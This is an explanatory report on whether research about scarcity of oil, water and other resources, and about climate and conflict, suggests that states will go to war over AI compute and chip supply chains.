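# What research on resource scarcity and interstate conflict implies for competition over AI compute

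## What is compute, and why might states fight over it?

Compute is the processing capacity that companies, laboratories and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The word covers advanced chips, the data centres that house them and the power they draw. Governments now treat it as a strategic good. The United States restricts its sale to China, China subsidises its own chipmakers, and officials and analysts compare it with oil. The comparison reflects a fear that states will threaten or use military force to get compute, or to keep a rival from getting it. No state has yet gone to war over chips, so the nearest evidence concerns oil, water and minerals. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether states fight over these resources.

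### From design to data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an AI chip in software, laying out billions of transistors, and send the files to a fab, a chip factory usually owned by another company. Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

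The fab prints the design onto a disc of silicon in layers. For each layer, it projects patterned light onto a light-sensitive coating and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. This process is called lithography, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. The engineer Rakesh Kumar notes in a book excerpt, *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026), that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce and steer this light. Making these machines is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that one firm or country controls and that nobody can soon replace.

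Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026), which uses figures from the same research firm as Focus Taiwan. The 72.5 percent figure understates TSMC's share of AI chips, because the contract market includes older and simpler chips. Kumar puts TSMC's share of advanced chips above 90 percent, and Stanford HAI find that it makes almost every leading AI chip. Most of its fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims.

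A processor also needs memory close by, or it sits idle waiting for data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of sales, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Samsung had probably moved ahead by the third quarter, according to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that 권 (2026) describes in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Memory production is concentrated, but buyers can still bargain with three competing suppliers, whereas ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

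The next step is packaging, in which technicians mount the processor and its memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring, so that data can pass between them fast enough. TSMC leads in packaging too. The finished parts go into servers, which go by the thousand into data centres.

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million units, up by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022. It also counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The research group Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate where the chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Ownership is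 even more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Compute can be in one country and its owner in another. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that slow permits and crowded power grids at home push American firms to build abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates offer them cheap energy. A data centre in the Gulf may belong to an American company, run on Taiwanese-made chips and lie within range of Iranian drones.

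### Shortage, gap and denial

People who call compute scarce can mean that the industry makes less of it than buyers want (a shortage), that a rival has more of it (a gap), or that a supplier refuses to sell it (denial).

Memory is clearly in short supply in 2026. Revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, was 369 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before, at nearly $200 billion, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Manufacturers shipped only about 4 percent more memory, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Counterpoint expects most of the big new chip factories to start production only in 2028. TSMC's most advanced production lines are also full, 蘇 reports.

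In an interview, *The Endless Chip War* (2026), Kumar lists chip shortages in 1994–95, 1998, 2000, 2011 and 2020–23, with causes ranging from a boom in personal computers to an earthquake in Japan. Demand for chips swings and fabs are expensive, so manufacturers add capacity cautiously and run short when demand jumps. Kumar thinks today's stakes are different from those in earlier decades but "not necessarily higher", which may underrate AI. Still, this history suggests that a chip shortage is not in itself a geopolitical emergency, since it affects friends and enemies alike and usually ends when somebody builds another fab.

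A gap between countries differs from a shortage because it is relative. If every fab doubled its output and every country doubled its purchases, the shortage would ease, but the American lead over China would stay the same in proportion and double in number of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the size of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. More production closes such a gap only if the extra chips go to the side that is behind, which the leading side wants to prevent.

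Governments can choose to deny compute to other states. American export controls bar Chinese firms from buying the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The controls also hold back China's own production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it loses access to foreign memory. The United States similarly kept chip technology from the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Some chips still reach China through smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

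Shortages, gaps between states, and denial reinforce one another. Denying a state chips widens the gap, and it does more harm during a shortage, when nobody has spare chips to sell unofficially. But the three give states different grievances, and anyone who argues from the price of memory to a war between the United States and China has switched from one grievance to another.

### The new oil

The comparison of compute with oil has official backing. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership of governments to secure the AI supply chain. Its architect, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, said that the last century ran on oil and steel, and that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it" (Evertiq, *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains*, 2026). The declaration itself does not mention oil (NE Global, *U.S.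 launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*). Its signatories promise to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to cooperate on a long list of goods that includes network infrastructure, compute and advanced manufacturing. The European Union joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, controllable, concentrated, and useful to both economies and armies. The essay maintains that compute still matters even though Chinese labs, short of chips, have learned to train good models with fewer of them. It argues that when algorithms become more efficient, researchers train larger models and serve more users instead of buying fewer chips. It also rejects the idea that scarcity helps, since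 governments would then tax imports of AI chips, and in fact they compete for them. This reasoning seems right, but it shows only that states have reason to want compute, not that they have reason to fight for it.

The standard analogy for AI is oil, though some compare it to nuclear technology instead. One attraction of the oil analogy is that private companies develop chips and AI and sell them for many civilian uses, which is how oil spread but not how nuclear weapons did. The analogy fits less well on geography, because oil lies in the ground in particular places, while compute depends on several chokepoints at once and has no single point of capture. CSIS concedes this even though it argues for the analogy.

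In November 2026, analysts at Deutsche Bank found that the world's chip exports were now worth more than its oil and gas exports. Over the four quarters to March 2026, chip exports were worth about $1.61 trillion and oil and gas exports $1.53 trillion, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *美元升值背后* (2026). Over the four quarters to June, the figures were $1.60 trillion and $1.47 trillion. Mallika Sachdeva, a strategist at the bank, wrote of a "chip-dollar" replacing the petrodollar: Asian chip exporters now invest their surpluses in American shares, much as Gulf monarchies once invested theirs in American government debt, as Ma (2026) explains in *Forget petrodollars, 'chip-dollars' show U.S. power now flows from tech dominance*.

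Chip exports extended their lead over oil and gas between March and June because oil and gas exports fell while chip exports stayed flat. War with Iran had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, where the flow of crude dropped from 21.6 million barrels a day in late 2025 to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to 财联社. The value of chip exports also partly reflects the soaring price of memory. Export value measures how much money changes hands, and many goods trade in enormous volumes without anyone expecting a war over them. Ke (2026), in the newsletter essay *Is Chips the New Oil?*, accepts the measurement but objects that oil mattered because of how it was used, including as an input that nothing could replace at short notice and as a tool that governments could withhold.

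### From wanting compute to fighting for it

To get from "compute is the new oil" to "states will fight over compute", one needs four premises:

1. Compute is vital. States need it for their prosperity or their defence, and nothing else will do.
2. Compute is scarce, in at least one of the three senses above.
3. Force can secure it. An attacker would end up with working compute, or would at least keep it from a rival.
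4. Force beats the alternatives, which include buying compute, building it, smuggling it, renting it abroad and making do with less.

The "new oil" writers argue mostly for the first two premises. The fear of conflict depends mainly on the last two, which governments take seriously enough to plan around. Kumar describes war games in the United States, China and Taiwan about what would happen to TSMC's fabs in an invasion. The rest of this report tests each premise against the record of oil, water and minerals.

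Testing them requires a measure of conflict. Interstate conflict means the threat, display or use of military force by one state against another, from a brief incident to war. The standard data come from the Correlates of War project, which political scientists began in the 1960s and which calls each such case a militarized interstate dispute. Coders search histories and news reports back to 1816 and grade each dispute by its most serious act: a threat, a display of force such as a naval manoeuvre, a use of force such as a blockade or a raid, or war, for which the usual threshold is 1,000 battle deaths. Researchers then typically take every pair of states in every year and ask what made a dispute more likely to begin.

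The measure has two limits that matter for compute. First, it excludes economic coercion such as licences, tariffs and export bans, so it leaves out most of the struggle between the United States and China over chips so far. Second, the coders record whether a state wanted to change a border, a policy or a government, but not whether a resource lay behind the dispute. Researchers studying oil have to work out separately where the oil was. Similarly, Chinese manoeuvres around Taiwan count as displays of force, but the coding does not show whether chips had anything to do with them.

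### Why scarcity does not explain war by itself

Even if all four premises hold, they don't explain why states would fight instead of making a deal. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in 1995 in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things, so two states would both be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division they would end up with after fighting.

The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let states A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, say a year's output of chips. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any peaceful deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both better off than war. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and the costs are 0.1 and 0.15, every share for A between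 0.5 and 0.75 will do. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so it exists whenever war costs anything at all. (Fearon assumes that neither state enjoys risk and that the prize can be split at any point.)

If compute becomes scarcer, so that the prize is worth four times as much while the cost of fighting stays the same, the costs fall to a quarter of their previous size relative to the prize. The range then narrows to shares between 0.575 and about 0.64. The states have less room for error, but a deal that both prefer to fighting still exists. Scarcity can therefore explain what states will quarrel about, and perhaps how bitterly, but not why they fail to settle.

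The first of Fearon's three explanations is private information. Each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and each has a motive to exaggerate, so neither can take the other's word. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while the Japanese thought their own chances were about even. The two sides could not have settled this disagreement by talking frankly without Japan giving away its plans. In a dispute over compute, states might hide how far a secret AI programme has got, or how long they could manage without imported chips.

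The second explanation is commitment problems. Two states may reject a bargain that suits both now because one of them will later be stronger and cannot commit to keeping the terms. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still can. The problem is worst when the disputed resource is a source of power, because each concession weakens a state in later bargaining. Compute is such a resource if it strengthens armies and economies as much as its promoters expect.

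The last explanation is indivisible stakes, which are prizes that the parties cannot split or believe they cannot. Fearon doubted that these explain many wars, because states can usually pay each other compensation or trade one issue against another. Chips are very easy to divide, since a government can license ten thousand or fifty thousand of them. Sovereignty over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, is much harder to share.

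## Does scarcity lead states to war?

If Fearon is right, scarcity alone should seldom lead to war. In the early 1990s, a team led by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon of the University of Toronto looked for cases in which scarcity of renewable resources had led to violence of any kind. They studied mainly cropland, forests, fresh water and fish. His *On the Threshold* (1991) set out the hypotheses, and his *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994) reported the findings. The team expected scarcity to cause mostly civil violence, and they found little evidence that it caused wars between states.

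### How scarcity might cause violence

Homer-Dixon traces scarcity to three sources. People can damage a resource or use it up, population growth can leave less for each person, and unequal access can let a few people take large shares and leave less for everyone else. These sources often combine, and he describes two common patterns.

In resource capture, a powerful group sees that a resource is becoming scarce and changes the rules to get more of it. In the 1970s, drought and the prospect of food shortages led governments along the Senegal River to plan dams that would allow intensive farming nearby. The plans raised land values. Mauritania's elite, mostly white Moors, then rewrote the land law and in effect cancelled the rights of black Mauritanians to farm, herd and fish along the river. In 1989, killings in the valley set off ethnic violence in Mauritania and Senegal. Several hundred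 people died, Mauritania expelled about 70,000 of its black citizens, and the two states nearly went to war.

In ecological marginalization, people without access to good land move to fragile land and ruin it. Landless labourers in the Philippines left the fertile lowlands for steep hillsides, where they cleared the forest and the soil washed away. Communist insurgents found many recruits among them.

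Scarcity then leads to violence through migration, economic decline and weakened states. Migrants may clash with local people. The Toronto researchers estimated that migration from Bangladesh, driven largely by a land shortage, had added 12 to 17 million people to neighbouring parts of India. In 1983, members of the Lalung tribe in Assam killed nearly 1,700 Bengalis in one village in five hours. Economic decline gives people a reason to rebel. It also cuts the government's revenue just when the government needs to spend more on irrigation, dams and aid to the displaced, so the state is less able to prevent a revolt.

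Homer-Dixon found "little empirical support" for the idea that scarcity of renewable resources causes war between states. He reviewed a list of twelve twentieth-century conflicts involving resources, compiled by the researcher Arthur Westing, and found that oil or minerals were at issue in ten. The other two were the 1969 Soccer War between El Salvador and Honduras, which he attributed to migration, and the Cod War of 1972–73 between Britain and Iceland, which involved very little violence. He did suggest that scarcity could lead to war indirectly, if a government became a military dictatorship to control unrest and then attacked a neighbour to distract its people.

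Homer-Dixon gives two reasons why states fight less over renewable resources than over nonrenewable ones. A government can turn oil and ores into military power quickly, while captured forests and cropland produce wealth slowly, if at all. The countries that depend most on renewable resources also tend to be poor, so they lack the means to attack. Neither reason applies to compute. Armies can use it directly, and the states competing hardest for it, the United States and China, are rich and heavily armed. His finding is therefore weak evidence that states won't fight over chips.

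The contrast with oil is also less certain than it looks. Westing picked conflicts that involved resources, so his list can't show how often states needed a resource and did not fight. The presence of oil in a conflict doesn't prove that anyone fought to get it. Emily Meierding argues in *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* that states have avoided major wars for oil.

### Objections to the Toronto research

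Nils Petter Gleditsch (1998), in *Armed Conflict and the Environment*, listed nine faults in research on the environment and conflict. One was that researchers chose cases in which they already knew that conflict had occurred. Suppose that 40 countries suffer severe scarcity, 40 others have none, and 8 countries in each group have civil wars. The risk of civil war is 20 percent in both groups, so scarcity makes no difference. But someone who studies only the 8 countries with both scarcity and war will find scarcity in every case, and can probably tell a convincing story about how it led to each war.

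Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon (2000), in *The Environment and Violent Conflict*, replied that they had chosen such cases deliberately. They distinguished a causal effect, which is how much a cause changes the likelihood of an outcome, from a causal mechanism, which is how it does so. Statistics can measure the effect, but finding the mechanism requires tracing events step by step in particular cases. They gave the example of smoking, which researchers knew was correlated with cancer for many years before they worked out exactly how it caused the disease. The Toronto group said it had made claims only about mechanisms, and never about how powerful scarcity was compared with other causes.

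This is a fair defence of the case studies, but it undermines the forecasts, because judging how likely an outcome is requires knowing the size of the effect as well as the mechanism. In 1994 Homer-Dixon predicted an upsurge of scarcity-related violence in the coming decades. He also warned that environmental pressures might break up China, which has so far remained intact.

Hauge and Ellingsen (1998), in *Beyond Environmental Scarcity*, compared all countries between 1980 and 1992, including peaceful ones, and found that deforestation, degraded land and scarce fresh water raised the risk of armed conflict within a country. But a country's economic development and type of government predicted conflict better. The first finding supports Homer-Dixon's view that scarcity has an effect, and the second supports another of Gleditsch's complaints, that researchers had neglected politics and economics.

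Schwartz and his co-authors denied neglecting politics, since weak states are central to their model, but they agreed that democracy deserved more attention. They also rejected the view that scarcity is merely a symptom of bad government. Scarcity can itself change politics, as it did in Mauritania, and some of its causes are physical, such as the depth of the soil on a hillside or how easily seawater gets into an aquifer. Better government also can't restore lost topsoil.

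The geographers Nancy Peluso and Michael Watts made a different criticism in *Violent Environments* (2001), a book they edited. They argued that research should begin with who controls a resource and how they keep others out, because scarcity results from those relations. They restated this argument in *Exchange on Violent Environments* (2003), a debate with Homer-Dixon. They argued that when an elite seizes land, he studies the shortage that follows and pays too little attention to the seizure. They also found his notion of "context", the social conditions with which scarcity interacts, too vague to explain anything.

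Homer-Dixon accused them of caricature. His 1999 book, *Environment, Scarcity, and Violence*, states that scarcity is "never a sole or sufficient cause" of violence. He pointed out that they had dropped the word "probably" when quoting his forecast that such violence "will probably increase". He accepted that he had paid too little attention to the global economy and to consumption in rich countries, but insisted that nature sometimes has effects of its own.

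Whoever is right about farmland, Peluso and Watts offer the better starting point for compute. Chinese firms are short of the best AI chips largely because of American export controls, not a natural limit like soil depth or rainfall. A study of the shortage that treated the controls as background would miss the main grievance. Physical limits matter earlier in the supply chain, since fabs take years to build and few engineers know how to run the most advanced ones, but people made those limits and can change them.

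Economists object that scarcity tends to correct itself. When a resource runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for new supplies and develop substitutes. A country can also sell other goods and import what it lacks. The economist Julian Simon concluded from the historical record that human ingenuity prevents any lasting fall in living standards, and Gleditsch leaned towards this view.

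The Toronto group accepted that markets often work this way but gave three reasons for doubting that they always do. First, they argued, Simon extrapolated from two unusually good centuries. Second, he relied on world averages, which conceal regions where the number of hungry people had not fallen. Third, ingenuity does not always appear when and where people need it, because inventing and spreading a new technology takes working markets, schools, laboratories and governments, which scarcity can damage. This last point is persuasive for poor countries but much less so for the United States and China, which have more engineers and research money than almost any other country. China's difficulty is that the United States, which restricts its imports, is also trying to slow its development of substitutes.

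### Have states fought over water?

If scarcity leads states to war, fresh water should be the most likely cause. Nobody can live without it, it crosses borders, and international law on sharing it is vague. The 1997 United Nations convention on international watercourses calls for both "equitable use", which upstream states stress, and avoiding significant harm, which downstream states stress because it protects the water they already use. In 1995 Ismail Serageldin, a vice-president of the World Bank, predicted that "the wars of the next century will be about water". Even Homer-Dixon thought river water was the renewable resource most likely to cause an interstate war.

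*Conflict and cooperation along international waterways* (Wolf, 1998) looked for conflicts over water in a dataset of 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994. The dataset defines a crisis as a dispute in which a state saw a threat to its basic values, had limited time to decide, and faced a high probability of military hostilities. A search of the case files for words related to water found four disputes in which water was at least part of the cause, and other research added three. None of the seven was a war, and in three of them nobody fired a shot. The only war over water that Wolf could find was between the Sumerian cities of Lagash and Umma, about 4,500 years ago.

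Wolf found no evidence that water was a cause or a goal of any Arab–Israeli war. This includes the Six-Day War of 1967, the case writers cite most often, which was supposedly fought in part over the Jordan River. Israel and Syria did exchange fire over water in 1951–53 and again in 1964–66. But the last exchange, in July 1966, stopped Syria's work on the disputed diversion project, and the war broke out almost a year later.

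Wolf's count covers only disputes between states over water as a scarce resource. It excludes attacks on dams and wells in wars about something else, as well as violence within countries, which is much more common. Within the United States, California farmers have blown up a pipeline meant for Los Angeles, and in 1934 Arizona sent its militia and a ferry boat to stop a dam on the Colorado River. Wolf concludes that water conflicts tend to be more violent at smaller geographical scales.

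Over the same century, states signed 145 treaties on sharing and managing water. Wolf's group later built a larger database that records cooperation as well as conflict, described in *Geography of international water conflict and cooperation* (Yoffe, Fiske and colleagues, 2004). *Water Can Be a Pathway to Peace, Not War* (Wilson Center, 2006) reports that the researchers found far more cooperative events (1,228) than hostile ones over half a century. Only 37 disputes involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and a neighbour.

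The number of treaties may overstate how friendly these relations are, because states can also avoid war over a resource when the weaker one gives way. South Africa tried for thirty years to negotiate a project to bring water from the mountains of Lesotho. In 1986 it backed a coup there, and within months the new government agreed to the project. South Africa said it acted because Lesotho sheltered anti-apartheid guerrillas. Homer-Dixon accepts that this was a key motive but suspects that water was another. Wolf cites the resulting treaty as an example of shared interests, since South Africa got water and Lesotho got electricity. Both may be right. Wolf also classes 52 of the 145 treaties as agreements between states of unequal power, and 116 have no known means of enforcement.

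Even if water has caused no modern wars, it could still make smaller clashes more likely. *Shared Rivers and Interstate Conflict* (Toset, Gleditsch and Hegre, 2000) tested this using data on militarized interstate disputes. Because neighbours fight more than distant states, it compared neighbours that share a river with other neighbours, and found that those sharing a river fought more. But the data did not show whether they were fighting about water. For example, a river that forms a border can shift its course and leave the two sides arguing over land.

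In *Conflicts over Shared Rivers*, Gleditsch, Furlong and colleagues (2006) used better data to test whether scarcity explained the link between shared rivers and conflict. If it did, disputes should be more common during droughts and where more of the river basin lies upstream in another state, but neither made a difference. Dry countries did have more conflict, though less so when the basin was large. Larger basins were themselves associated with more conflict, which suggests that plentiful water might cause more trouble than scarce water. Researchers at the same Oslo institute later repeated the analysis with fuller data and a better measure of contact between neighbours, and concluded that shared rivers had no demonstrable effect on conflict. Nearly all neighbouring states share a river, so the earlier studies had compared them with a small and partly misclassified group recorded as sharing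 none.

Cooperation over water is still more common than conflict, but *Tracking Conflict and Cooperation over the World's International Freshwater Resources* (Caplan, McCracken and colleagues, 2023) reports that conflicts have increased slightly since 2000. Most arise over the quantity of water or because one country builds a dam without its neighbours' agreement. In April 2025, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, India suspended the treaty under which it shares the Indus with Pakistan. The two countries exchanged strikes the next month over the attack, not the river, but India had used the treaty to put pressure on Pakistan.

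### Why water rarely causes war, and whether compute is similar

An attack over water makes sense only for a state that is downstream and strong. An upstream state already has the water, and a weak downstream state would probably lose. In his 1999 book, which Schwartz and colleagues quote, Homer-Dixon names three conditions for war: the upstream country threatens to cut the flow substantially, the two countries have a history of hostility, and the downstream country believes it is stronger. Very few river basins meet all three. Egypt and Ethiopia came close, and in 1980 Egypt's President Sadat threatened force if Ethiopia blocked the Nile. Yet Ethiopia built and filled a giant dam on the Blue Nile and opened it in September 2025, and Egypt did not attack.

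Even a strong downstream state has poor military options. Bombing a dam would send the flood into its own territory. Wolf argues that to seize the river, the state would have to occupy and depopulate the whole watershed, because anyone left upstream could pollute the water.

In the compute supply chain, the United States resembles a strong upstream state because it can cut off China without attacking. China, the downstream state, can't expect to end American export controls by force. Taiwan is also upstream, but it is much weaker than China, and it applies American restrictions on what TSMC may sell to China. On paper, China and Taiwan meet Homer-Dixon's conditions for war better than most states that share a river. But Taiwan did not devise the restrictions, so an attack on the island would hit the manufacturer and leave the US government free to tighten them. Whether China could run captured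 fabs depends on the suppliers that keep them working.

The second reason is that desalinated seawater is a cheap substitute for natural fresh water. When Wolf wrote, desalination cost about a dollar per cubic metre. Asked whether water had influenced the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, an Israeli military analyst said that a week's fighting cost as much as five desalination plants.

No substitute for advanced chips is as cheap or as easy to get as the substitutes for water. Still, the argument requires only that the alternatives, such as smuggling chips or renting them abroad, cost less than a war, and several probably do. But they can't reliably provide compute quickly. A country can build a desalination plant in a few years, while replacing ASML's lithography machines could take far longer. If leaders believed that whoever led in AI over the next few years would dominate afterwards, a substitute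 that arrived in ten years would do little to reassure them. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which is seldom as severe in disputes over rivers because a neighbour with more water does not usually become a greater military threat.

Finally, states that share a river must keep dealing with each other, and they often gain from working together. The best dam sites tend to be upstream and the best farmland downstream, so one dam can generate power for one country and steady the flow for the other's farmers. Thailand helped pay for a hydroelectric project in Laos in return for some of the electricity. Cooperation can continue even during a war. The Mekong Committee, which four countries founded in 1957, kept exchanging data throughout the Vietnam War, and Israel and Jordan held secret talks about water while they were still legally at war.

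Trade in chips also benefits both sides, and American chipmakers have lobbied to keep their Chinese customers. But the two governments hope to end their dependence on each other, which states that share a river cannot do. China is building its own supply chain to avoid needing American technology, and the United States restricts sales because it fears what China would do with the chips. Because both expect to need each other less in future, they have less incentive to keep a bargain now. Wolf found that river commissions did best when states set them up well before a crisis, as on the Mekong. The nearest equivalent for compute is Pax Silica, which does not include China.

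## What does the climate and conflict dispute teach about measuring scarcity?

The studies of shared rivers compared some pairs of countries with others, and the results changed when researchers corrected the comparison group. Researchers who study climate and conflict try to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself in different years. They use weather as a proxy for scarcity because a hot or dry year can ruin harvests and governments don't control when one comes. Economists and political scientists have argued since 2009 about what this method shows, often using the same data. Nearly all of the evidence concerns civil wars, riots and crime, so it doesn't directly show whether states will fight over chips. But the dispute shows how much an estimate of scarcity's effect depends on what researchers count, what they hold constant and which places they study.

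### Hot years and civil war in Africa

In 2009 the economists Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel and three colleagues reported that civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa were more common in hotter years. They used data for 1981 to 2002, and counted a country as having a civil war in any year when more than 1,000 people died in battle. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, give the general form of the method:

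*conflict*ᵢₜ = *β* × *climate*ᵢₜ + *μ*ᵢ + *θ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *i* is a country and *t* is a year. The researchers want to know *β*, how much conflict changes when the climate variable rises by one unit. The constant *μ* takes a separate value for each country and accounts for everything about it that stays the same, such as its terrain or colonial history. The constant *θ* takes a separate value for each year and accounts for anything that affects all countries that year. (Burke's team instead gave each country its own trend over time.) The error, *ε*, is whatever remains. The equation compares each country with itself, so Nigeria's hotter years are compared with its cooler ones and not with Norway's. Since the weather varies almost at random from year to year, a difference in conflict between those years is probably due to the weather.

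The original estimate was that an extra 1°C raised the chance of civil war in the same year by 4.3 percentage points. This is a large effect, because only about 11 percent of the country-years in the data had a civil war.

Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, tried other models and other measures of heat, drought and war, and concluded in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars* (2010) that climate was a poor predictor of armed conflict. He thought the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, weak economies and the end of the Cold War explained the wars better. *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence*, a later study of smaller areas within countries, lists his main complaints: Burke's team had left out relevant violence in the Sahel, set the death threshold too high, picked two decades in which warming and conflict happened to rise together,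 and used a separate constant for each country.

Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010), in *Climate and Civil War*, responded by changing their model one step at a time.

| Version of the analysis | Effect of 1°C (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample, 1981–2002 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Newer conflict data, three more countries | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Newer conflict data, Buhaug's climate data | 7.3 | 3.2 |
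| Only the first year of each large war | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| All wars with more than 25 deaths a year | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Another temperature record, up to 2002 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| The same temperature record, 2003–2008 | −1.2 | 1.9 |

The standard error measures an estimate's imprecision, and the true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For the original result, that range runs from about zero to 8.7, so the evidence for an effect was already borderline.

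The estimated effect is larger with Buhaug's climate data, so the choice of weather records doesn't explain the disagreement. The definition of war matters more, since the estimate falls to 1.4 when smaller wars count too. Burke and colleagues argue that heat may turn small wars into large ones without starting new ones, because people whose harvest has failed have less to lose by joining a rebellion. This is plausible, but they proposed it in response to a critic, and it needs a separate test.

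The estimate for smaller wars is also very imprecise, with a range from −6 to almost 9 that includes both zero and the original 4.3. Hsiang and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a study can rule out zero and whether it can rule out a large effect, and this one can't rule out either. Hsiang and Meng (2014), in *Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa*, applied the same reasoning to Buhaug's reanalysis and found that it did not reject the original result. They may be right, but failing to reject an unreliable estimate doesn't make it reliable. O'Loughlin, Linke and Witmer (2014) drew a more cautious lesson from the exchange in the title of their comment, *Modeling and Data Choices Sway Conclusions about Climate-Conflict Links*.

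The effect also depends on the years studied. It disappears in 2003–2008, and the gap between that period and the earlier one is about twice its standard error, so chance would seldom produce it. Burke and colleagues accept that the link weakened. They suggest that faster economic growth, more democracy and more peacekeeping made African countries less sensitive to the weather, and they treat the later years as a separate question rather than a failed test. A forecaster can't set those years aside so easily, because the next decade will also differ from the period in which the link was found. Conflict has since increased worldwide, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) counts 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most on record, in a year of record heat.

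### What to hold constant

In some of his models, Buhaug controlled for each country's income in the previous year. This seems sensible because poor countries have more civil wars, but heat also lowers incomes. If hot years cause war only by making farmers poorer, then comparing hot and cool years with the same income will make heat appear to have no effect, even though it caused the wars. Economists call income a "bad control" in this case because it is part of the path from cause to effect.

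In other models, Buhaug dropped the separate constant for each country. Hotter African countries tend to be poorer and less democratic, so without the constants, the effects of those differences can be mistaken for an effect of heat, or can hide one.

Burke's team has the stronger argument about whether heat causes war. But Buhaug also wanted to know what explains the wars, and poverty and exclusion may well explain more than heat does. Hsiang and colleagues use crime to illustrate the difference. The number of police on New York's streets may affect how much crime the city has on a given day, even though population explains far more of the difference in crime between New York and North Dakota. Similarly, heat could influence when a country has a war, while poverty and exclusion influence which countries have wars.

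A study of compute would have the same problem. If a state that loses access to chips builds up its army in response, and the buildup leads to war, a researcher who holds military spending constant will miss the effect of losing the chips.

### Averaging the studies

By 2013 there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies into one estimate. Hsiang and colleagues collected 60 studies, on subjects from drivers honking in the heat to the fall of empires. They left out studies that only compared one place with another, and reran many of the rest with the equation above. To put the results on one scale, they measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the weather, which is roughly the size of a usual swing in a given place.

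A swing of that size towards heat or extreme rainfall raised violence between individuals by an average of 2.3 percent and conflict between groups, including civil wars, riots and land invasions, by 11.1 percent. These are relative increases, unlike the percentage points in the table. If a country has a 10 percent risk of civil war in a normal year, an 11.1 percent increase raises it to 11.1 percent. In *Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) found similar effects for temperature across 55 studies, including an 11.3 percent increase in group conflict.

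The averages weight each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise studies count more. If one study finds an effect of 20 percent with a standard error of 10, and another finds 5 percent with a standard error of 2, the second counts 25 times as much, and the average is about 5.6 percent.

In 2014 Buhaug and colleagues objected that many of the studies pooled in the meta-analysis covered the same African countries in the same years, so the average looked more certain than it was. They also doubted that one number could describe riots, land grabs and civil wars together. And they thought the selection favoured strong results, because the meta-analysis used one climate measure from each study and left out some later work with different conclusions.

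Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, replied that they had already checked for overlap, and that the average effect would still differ significantly from zero even if every pair of studies were correlated at 0.7. Their model also allowed effects to vary between studies. On selection, they said they had left out only exact replications and had used each study's stated main result.

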